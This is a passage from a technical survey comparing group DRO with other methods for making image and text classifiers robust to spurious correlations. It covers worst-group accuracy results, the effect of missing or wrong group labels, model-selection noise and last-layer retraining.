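Delzer and Bender limited most of their image datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version of each dataset, the shortcut agrees with the label for 98% of images in both classes. That leaves two minority groups, each with 8 training and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the values of the spurious attribute, and only the other class has a minority group, again with 8 training images.

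In Squares, an artificial dataset, the network judges whether a small square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In Smiling, which uses CelebA photographs, the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark, and in Blond it is gender. In Camelyon17, the task is to find breast cancer in tissue images, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals. Follicles, a set of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, keeps its natural imbalance, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

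Delzer and Bender first trained a ResNet-18 with ERM on each dataset, starting from random parameters, and then tried to correct it. They compared group DRO with last-layer retraining, which used a small group-balanced part of the training set, and with three methods that start from an analysis of what the network responds to:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes it.
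- RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction.
- CFKD edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher picks out the edits that changed only the shortcut, and these images join the training set with their original labels.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. All the methods except CFKD used correct group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
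|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 4.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 42.7 | 1.5 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 39.4 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 |
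| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 53.9 | 23.0 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven of the nine settings, and a higher average of the four group accuracies in five. Its worst-group accuracy was lower than RR-ClArC's in seven settings and lower than CFKD's in six, but about the same as P-ClArC's. Its best result was on asymmetric Camelyon17, where CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy.

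On symmetric Squares, group DRO corrected about half of the errors on the minority groups, but lower accuracy on the majority groups offset much of that gain. The average over the four groups rose only from 51.1% to 61.3%. The worst group's accuracy was 50.3%, so the two majority groups averaged at most 72.3%, down from nearly 100%. With two classes, 50.3% is no better than guessing.

These results may understate what group DRO can do. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks already trained with ERM, so that every method would start from the same model. In seven of the nine settings, the network already classified every training image correctly. The losses that group DRO uses to set its weights were therefore close to zero at the start, and training often needed several hundred epochs. Training with group DRO and a strong penalty from the beginning might have kept the network from memorising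 the eight images.

The comparison with CFKD is also uneven. CFKD's teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This teacher gave CFKD, but not group DRO, information about the minority groups, although an expert could supply it in practice.

Tuning was a problem for the four methods that used group labels, because Delzer and Bender chose those models by average group accuracy on the validation set, where most minority groups had two images. A network that is right half the time on such a group has a 25% chance of classifying both images correctly, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong. With many settings to compare, a poor model can easily be chosen by luck. In Follicles, which has more minority examples, the five corrected models scored within about four points of each other.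 Its test groups are also small, though, which is probably why four methods have exactly the same score.

### No minority examples at all

If the minority groups have no training examples, group DRO can't calculate a loss for them and upsampling can't draw from them. The shortcut predicts the label correctly in every remaining example, so a model that relies entirely on it can have a low loss in every group that has examples. No choice of group weights can then penalise the model for ignoring the core feature.

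In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC dataset. The shortcut was faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. It agreed with the diagnosis in 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of the training images.

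Their main measure was the gap in sensitivity (the share of diseased cases a model detects) between images on which the shortcut points to the right answer and images on which it points to the wrong one. A gap of 1 means the model detects every diseased case in the first set and none in the second. The table gives the average gap over five training runs.

| Data and shortcut | ERM, 95% | Group DRO, 95% | ERM, 85% | Group DRO, 85% | ERM, 75% | Group DRO, 75% |
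|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| X-rays, random square | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Skin, noise | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Skin, fixed square | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Skin, random square | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

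Group DRO always narrowed the gap when the square was in a random place but never for noise. At 95%, its gap was at least 0.8 in four of the six cases, so it had lost most of its value while some minority examples remained. Tuning may be part of the reason, because group DRO depends heavily on the right amount of regularisation. Boland and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors recommended and did not adjust them to these data.

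At 100%, there are no minority examples and group DRO does not apply, so Boland and colleagues did not test it. ERM had a gap of 0.99 or 1.00 on the X-rays with every shortcut. Their own method reduced this to 0.38 for noise, 0.08 for the fixed square and 0.04 for the random one. It first trains a teacher network on a fifth of the data, kept free of the shortcut, and then trains the main network to match the teacher's predictions at several layers. The teacher supplies the missing information, and even one trained on 56 skin images helped substantially. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that replaces parts of one image with patches from another, also lowered the gap for the random square on X-rays, to 0.13, but did almost nothing against noise.

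A group can also be empty because there are many groups. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 small pictures, each with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. Each therefore fails in about 400 pictures, but the expected number of pictures in which all four fail is 0.05.

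Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with ERM, 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with last-layer retraining. Networks trained on pictures with all four shortcuts randomised reached 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Group DRO did much better than ERM on the worst group, but still worse than guessing. It improved accuracy on a group with almost no training examples because it gave more weight to pictures in which one or two shortcuts fail, and these pictures provide evidence against each shortcut separately.

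### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has a single shortcut by design, but real photographs can have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to classify cars as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. Each car appears against an urban or rural background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other.

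A binary label and two binary attributes make eight groups. Both shortcuts give the right answer in 90.25% of the images, only one fails in 9.5%, and both fail in 0.25%, which is 10 of the 4,000 training images for each type of car.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images on which both shortcuts fail, so it can fail to reflect a change in reliance on one of them. Li and colleagues therefore weighted average accuracy by the groups' proportions in the training data, and measured the gap between that average and accuracy on images where only the background misleads, images where only the object does, and images where both do. They tested methods that use shortcut labels, including group DRO, and methods that infer them. Many of the methods reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on the other.

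Alavi offers an explanation for a simple linear classifier. The core feature and each shortcut have a strength, which depends on how reliably the feature predicts the label in training. For a shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the examples, the strength is

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

which is 2.9 at 95% and 0 at 50%. To classify an example, the model in effect adds the strengths of the features that point to the right label and subtracts those of the features that point to the wrong one. It is right if the total is positive.

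Suppose the core feature has a strength of 2, the background shortcut 3 and the object shortcut 2.5. The table shows what happens when training removes the background shortcut but not the object shortcut.

| Group | Total with both shortcuts | Total without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts right | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the background wrong | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the object wrong | 2.5 | −0.5 |
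| Both wrong | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The model now misclassifies cars beside a misleading object, although it used to classify them correctly. Its reliance on the object has not changed, since the strength is still 2.5. The new errors occur because the background no longer outweighs the object in these images. An increase in errors on one shortcut therefore does not prove that the model uses that shortcut more.

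Alavi's theorem concerns training on edited images, in which the shortcut takes a random value. In the same model with unlimited data, upsampling groups defined only by label and background has the same effect, because it makes each background equally common in both classes. This sets ρ to 50% and the strength to 0. A practitioner who has labelled only the background could therefore balance it perfectly and still make the model less accurate on images where the object is misleading.

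The theorem also implies that removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, and that the classifier is correct on every group once the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. So there is no need to remove every shortcut, but removing only some can lower accuracy on groups that were doing well.

Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a watermark that agreed with the label in 90% of the training images. The networks were much larger than the theory assumes. Randomising the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermarks instead lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and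 98.2% with both random.

The harm was larger with the cats and dogs. Alavi added four more shortcuts, for a total of eight, but randomised only the original four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on the groups in which only the new shortcuts misled the network.

The harm a remaining shortcut does depends on its strength. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on photographs with one or both of two shortcuts, natural backgrounds and added watermarks. The models relied heavily on the backgrounds and only weakly on the watermarks. Performance with both shortcuts usually fell between performance with each one alone. Removing only the watermark from such data may therefore leave the more harmful shortcut in place.

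A dataset may contain a second shortcut that nobody knows about. Li and colleagues discovered that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a widely used image-classification dataset, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Group DRO could not have addressed this shortcut before it was discovered, because ImageNet has no labels for the watermark.

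### Missing or wrong group labels

Several methods are designed to work without group labels for the training data. The best known, Just Train Twice (2021), trains a first model with ERM, then trains a second model with the training examples that the first got wrong upsampled. If the first model relies on the shortcut, its errors should fall mostly in the minority groups.

Just Train Twice depends on the first model making the right errors. In Waterbirds, a model that used only the background would misclassify exactly the 240 minority images, and the method would upsample all of them. A model that has memorised its training data makes no errors on it, so there would be nothing to upsample. Most of Delzer and Bender's networks had memorised theirs before correction. The first model therefore needs early stopping or strong regularisation, and researchers normally use a validation set with group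 labels to decide how much. Just Train Twice still needs some group labels, though fewer than group DRO.

Later methods infer the groups more directly. SSA uses a small set of examples with group labels to infer the groups of the rest, and then applies group DRO. GIC infers groups by comparing the training data with a reference set in which the shortcut behaves differently. Jo and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies in percent:

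| Method | Group labels for all training data? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| GIC | No | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| SSA | No | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.6 | 89.3 |

Just Train Twice closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and four fifths on CelebA. SSA almost matched group DRO on Waterbirds and matched it on CelebA, so accurately inferred group labels can replace most of the annotated ones when there is one known shortcut and the minority group is not too small.

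The results for Just Train Twice are less reliable than the table suggests. In Alavi's experiments it reached 80.6% on Waterbirds but only 49.8% on CelebA, barely above ERM's 44.8%. On Spawrious, a benchmark where location is the shortcut, it did worse than ERM in both versions tested. In the same experiments, group DRO reached 87.6% on CelebA and beat ERM in both Spawrious versions. Alavi used one optimiser for all the methods and always kept the model from the last epoch. This probably hurt Just Train Twice more than group DRO, because bad settings can spoil both its list of errors and its second round of training.

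The list of errors is harder to use when the data contain several shortcuts. With the four shortcuts added to the cats and dogs, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 0.2%. On UrbanCars it reached 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ERM and 80.5% for group DRO. It closed the gap for misleading backgrounds there but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points. The first model's errors are not labelled by the shortcut that caused them, so upsampling them can correct mainly the shortcut that caused the most errors.

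Group labels can also be present but wrong. When Sagawa and colleagues used lipstick instead of gender to define the groups in CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by only about 8 points. This was a favourable case, because lipstick is a close substitute for gender and the dataset is large.

In a harder test, Delzer and Bender inferred the groups of their small datasets with SpRAy, which clusters images by the regions or features that influenced the network's decision. They could not obtain usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the clusters by hand on a plot, already knowing which shortcut to look for. The table shows group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the other five datasets, in percent. The last column gives the share of images assigned to each minority group that actually belonged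 to it.

| Dataset | Before correction | Correct labels | Inferred labels | Accuracy of inferred minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 100 and 82 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 | 20 and 58 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 | 82 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 76 and 63 |

On Squares, where the inferred labels were almost perfect, the results hardly changed. On Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell by 37 points, to below that of the uncorrected network. The inferred minority group there was mostly right, but about a third of the labels in the other class were wrong.

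On Smiling, by contrast, group DRO did 36 points better with SpRAy's labels than with correct ones. SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there, so most of that group's weight would have gone to images for which the shortcut works. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the tiny validation sets, which made model selection unreliable. The same noise could account for some of the loss on Camelyon17, so the table is weak evidence of how much label errors harm group DRO.

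SpRAy also found features that nobody was looking for. In Camelyon17, it sometimes separated images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear in only one class. In Blond, it grouped people by background colour. Both features may have been real shortcuts in these small samples, but group DRO would then have balanced them instead of colour cast or gender.

### Shifts within a group

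Even with correct labels and enough examples, group DRO assumes that each group looks the same in deployment as in training. Jo and colleagues broke this assumption on purpose by changing only the minority group in three datasets:

- In CelebA, the blond men in the training set wore no glasses, and those in the test set all did.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test set.
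- In a coloured version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the minority digits were upright in training and turned by 90 degrees in the test set.

They compared group DRO with their own hierarchical version of it. Let $z(x)$ be the network's representation of an image just before its last layer, and let $\ell(z, y)$ be the loss when the last layer receives the representation $z$ and the label is $y$. The hierarchical version minimises

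$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\,\le\,\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(z', y)\Big].$$

At each step, the algorithm moves the representation of a training image a short way in the direction that raises the loss most. It then uses the loss at the new point to update both the group weights and the network. On Waterbirds, the representation of a waterbird on land can move 7.9 times as far as that of a landbird on land. This method also changes what the network learns from each image, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for small groups changes only how much each group counts.

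The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three training runs for the shifted data.

| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical, original | Hierarchical, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 90.4 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 90.8 | 93.7 ± 0.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 73.1 | 65.9 ± 8.2 | 73.6 | 71.8 ± 2.8 |

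On CelebA, group DRO lost 29.5 points under the shift. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men are a small part of the data. The hierarchical version still lost 18.3 points. The two methods performed about equally well on the original datasets.

The CelebA shift resembles the case of an empty group. Because the training set has no blond men with glasses, glasses on a man perfectly predict that he is not blond, and groups defined only by hair colour and gender cannot reveal this shortcut. In Waterbirds, the network could still learn what seabirds look like from the ones photographed on water, which may be why that shift did little damage.

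The shift in Waterbirds lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for group DRO and 1.4 points for the hierarchical version, from 94.1% and 95.1% on the original data with corrected labels. Without the corrections, group DRO seems to do better on the shifted data than on the original, which Jo and colleagues trace to three species that the dataset wrongly labels as waterbirds.

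## Comparisons of many methods and studies of learned features

Most of the experiments described so far compare a few methods on data with a known shortcut. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained three times with the best one. The datasets include Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and four medical ones.

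Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which training and test data can differ:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than in testing.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer in training than in testing.
- Attribute generalisation: some values of an attribute appear in testing but never in training.

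Without group labels, the methods consistently outperformed ERM only under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalisation, where reweighting the training data cannot supply the missing examples.

### Rankings with and without group labels

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with group labels for both training and validation data, for validation data only, and for neither. When the training data has no group labels, methods that need groups treat each class as a group, so group DRO minimises the loss of the worst class.

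The table gives average worst-group accuracy in percent for ERM and eight other methods. LISA trains on blends of two examples. Class-balanced loss is upweighting with a different formula for the weights. The last two methods refit only the final layer of an ERM network, one on held-out data and the other on the training data.

| Method | No group labels, 12 datasets | Group labels, 12 datasets | Group labels, 9 datasets |
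|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9 | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| LISA | 60.0 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| Class-balanced loss | 63.8 | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| Upweighting | 63.6 | 70.8 | 74.9 |
| Upsampling | 64.3 | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| Group DRO | 64.5 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| Last layer, held-out data | 66.2 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Last layer, training data | 66.1 | 70.4 | 73.5 |

The last column excludes three datasets whose summary figures do not match the paper's detailed results. On one of them, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 50.1% in the summary but 0% in the detailed results. Among the methods in the table, group DRO ranks third without group labels and fourth with them, about a point behind simple upweighting.

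The results in the columns with group labels are also optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose those models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. They call this selection method an oracle because nobody could use it in practice. The next table shows how much group DRO gained from each set of labels on the four standard benchmarks, and only its last column uses the oracle.

| Dataset | No group labels | Validation labels only | Training and validation labels |
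|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.1 | 73.1 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 68.3 | 78.5 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 64.1 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.5 | 69.5 | 70.6 |

Validation labels alone accounted for most of the gain on CivilComments and about half of it on CelebA and MultiNLI. They made no difference on Waterbirds, probably because half the birds of each type in its validation set are on the "wrong" background. A model that relies on the background does badly on both classes on that set, so class accuracy is enough to detect the problem.

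### Where group DRO ranks in 2025 and 2026

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent comparison. Its method, SCER, adds a penalty to a worst-group loss. SCER estimates a spurious direction from how the network's average representation differs between backgrounds within a class, and a core direction from how it differs between classes on the same background. The penalty discourages the last layer from using the spurious direction and encourages it to use the core direction.

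The comparison includes two other recent methods. PDE, from *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), starts training on a small part of the data and adds the rest gradually. ElRep, from *Elastic Representation* (2025), penalises the size of the network's representations. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs.

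| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 30.9 |
| Upsampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 72.2 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| ElRep | 88.8 | 91.4 | 72.1 | 46.5 |
| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 73.6 |

SCER leads group DRO by 12.6 points on Waterbirds, but by at most 2.4 points elsewhere. The large gap reflects tuning more than the methods themselves. Park and colleagues copied the group DRO scores from Yang and colleagues, except on coloured MNIST. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the step size for the group weights, but not the L2 penalty or the adjustment for small groups, both of which Sagawa and colleagues had found important. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned those two settings, their group DRO model reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, slightly above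 SCER.

Replacing 78.6% with 91.4% would also move group DRO from fourth to first in the nine-dataset average in Yang and colleagues' own study. That would be unfair to the other methods, which might also improve with more tuning, but it shows how close the top methods' averages are.

*Elastic Representation* reports that adding its penalty raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM, upweighting, subsampling, group DRO and PDE. Combining the penalty with group DRO or PDE gave the best results.

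Papers from 2026 often use group DRO as a reference point. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares its method with eight others, of which only group DRO receives group labels for all the training data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also includes group DRO as a baseline. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes last-layer retraining as an improvement on group DRO, but lists several methods that infer group labels and then train with group DRO.

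Group DRO can also be the last stage of a longer procedure. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) first trains a network to produce features that do not depend on the background, then fine-tunes it with group DRO. The group weights stay equal for the first few epochs because group DRO is very sensitive to random initialisation and to noisy minority examples early in training.

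Lower group losses do not guarantee better predictions. In *STaR-DRO*'s experiments on labelling text with codes and sub-codes, standard group DRO had a lower average group loss than ordinary fine-tuning, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 2.11 points lower for codes and 1.35 points lower for sub-codes.

### How researchers choose the final model

Every ranking depends on how the researchers choose the stopping point, the penalty and other settings. The usual procedure has four steps:

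1. Train models with several penalties and learning rates, and save a copy of each model after every epoch.
2. Use group labels to sort the validation examples into groups.
3. Measure each saved copy's accuracy on every group and record the lowest.
4. Keep the copy whose lowest accuracy is highest.

The second step requires group labels, even for methods that do not use them in training.

As a substitute that needs only class labels, Yang and colleagues tried stopping training when validation accuracy on the worst class peaked. Over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 2.4 points lower than with the oracle, compared with 10.2 points lower when training stopped at the best average accuracy. The substitute lost only 0.8 points on Waterbirds, where the validation set is unusually balanced, but 5.0 points on CelebA, where blond men are a tiny part of the blond class.

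Average accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing a training subset. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on different subsets containing 10% of Waterbirds. Classifiers with similar average accuracy differed widely in worst-group accuracy.

### When rankings are unreliable

Group labels do not help much if the smallest validation group has very few examples. Suppose it has 50 images and a model's true accuracy on such images is 80%. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

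$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 percentage points. The measured accuracy will therefore usually fall anywhere between about 69% and 91%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 images.

Testing two models on the same images removes some of this noise, but often not enough. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10 of the 50 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is still about 6.3 points, so a five-point lead would be weak evidence that one is better.

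Choosing the best of many models also biases its validation score upward. If 16 models all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 90% on the 50 images by luck. Real models tend to fail on the same images, so the bias is smaller, but a wider search still gives a method more chances to score well by luck.

Some of the benchmarks have groups this small. In NICO++, one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, each combination of label and context has at most 25 validation images and 50 test images, so upweighting's 4.1-point lead over group DRO amounts to about two test images. On CelebA, SCER's 2.4-point lead over group DRO amounts to about four of the 180 blond men in the test set. The error margins in such tables usually come from repeated training runs on the same test images, so they do not include the sampling error from small test groups.

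### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

A method can improve worst-group accuracy while making other measures worse. With group labels, Yang and colleagues' group DRO model had a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% for ERM. But its precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) was 61.5% on the worse of the two classes, compared with 76.4% for ERM. Its confidence was also less accurate, with an average calibration error of 8.0 points instead of 3.3.

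Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied prediction sets, which list every label that a model scores as plausible. A set covers an image if it contains the correct label. With one plausibility threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets covered 89% of all test images but only 51% of the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of this gap under every training method they tried, without changing the model. Robust training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller, and so more informative, but only with separate thresholds.

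### Retraining only the last layer

An ERM network may learn the core feature and still give the shortcut too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test images but 93.7% on images of the same birds on a plain grey background. For another network, trained with no minority images, the figures were 38.4% and 94%, so both networks had learned what the birds look like.

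This suggests a cheap repair, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest, which turns each input $x$ into a list of features $z(x)$.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and subsample it to balance the groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set $B$.

The new layer is a logistic regression with weights $w$ that minimise

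$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell(w; z(x), y) + \lambda \|w\|_1 .$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. This matters because the balanced set is small, with at most 532 images for Waterbirds, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights. The table compares the results with published group DRO results, in percent.

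| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, last layer | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and came within three points of it on MultiNLI. It needs no group labels for the training set, has only one setting to tune and takes minutes. But it fits the last layer to validation data, which group DRO uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, that means fitting to 133 additional images of waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on the training data instead worked considerably worse.

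Retraining with group labels can also fail when there are many small groups. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it lowered worst-group accuracy on NICO++, which has 60 classes and six contexts, from ERM's 37.6% to 23.7%.

### Better features or a better last layer?

Retraining the last layer can also test whether group DRO learns better core features than ERM. If it does, its network should still do better after both networks receive a new last layer fitted to the same balanced data. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) ran this experiment in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO.

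Izmailov and colleagues found similar results on CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and a set of satellite images. After last-layer retraining, neither group DRO nor upweighting beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO models on the four standard benchmarks, so their last layers were already close to optimal. They conclude that group DRO succeeds mainly by learning a better last layer.

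This also helps to explain why early stopping and strong penalties matter so much. Group DRO models that had trained for too long often had poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining the last layer recovered much of the lost accuracy because the core features were still there. On CelebA, ERM without an L2 penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the penalty strengths tested, but the highest after the last layer was retrained. Regularisation seems to affect mainly how the last layer uses the features.

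### Does group DRO only reweight existing features?

Izmailov and colleagues found that, in networks that started from pretrained parameters, the features learned with group DRO were no more useful for the task than those learned with ERM. The features may still have differed, because group DRO updates every layer and two networks with different features can support equally accurate last layers.

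Pretraining may explain much of this. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a new last layer and no other training on that dataset. ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% this way and 94.3% after further training on Waterbirds. When pretraining already supplies the core features, group DRO can add little, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. Training on the target data helped more on the other datasets.

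The choice of pretraining data can matter more than the choice of method. When Yang and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on Waterbirds with ERM, its worst-group accuracy was 51.2% with pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet images and 82.7% with pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images.

Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM learned much worse features on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and somewhat worse ones on CelebA, when networks started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones. They did not report whether group DRO would have learned better features. Delzer and Bender also started from random parameters, on small datasets, and found that group DRO beat last-layer retraining in seven of nine settings. This may be because the other layers also needed to change, or because retraining had very few minority examples to use.

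ERM does not always learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, where the digit was the shortcut. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer predicted the photograph's category poorly. When 1% of the images were exceptions, a new last layer did nearly as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* proves that, under its assumptions, a two-layer convolutional network trained with ERM learns the shortcut quickly while its representation of the core feature hardly changes from its random starting point. A new last layer would then have little information about the core feature to use.

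The kind of shift may also affect which part of the model benefits from balancing. Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the features and of the last layer separately. Under spurious correlation, balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing feature training lowered it by 0.3. Under attribute imbalance, balancing the last layer made no difference, and balancing feature training added 1.1 points. They conclude that ERM features are good enough only for some shifts, although the 1.1-point gain is small.

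Group DRO also had its clearest lead over last-layer retraining on MultiNLI, which they class as attribute imbalance. The lead was 3.0 points in Kirichenko and colleagues' table and 7.5 in Yang and colleagues'. Yet Izmailov and colleagues found little difference between the features that ERM and group DRO learned on this dataset. Group DRO's advantage there may come from fitting its last layer to far more data than last-layer retraining uses.

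A stronger test would be to train the same network from random parameters with ERM and with group DRO, on a task that pretraining cannot already solve. Researchers would then fit a new last layer for each network on the same large, balanced set of held-out examples. If, over several training runs and with enough test examples, the group DRO network were still clearly better on the worst group, it would have learned better features.

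## Studies on naturally collected data

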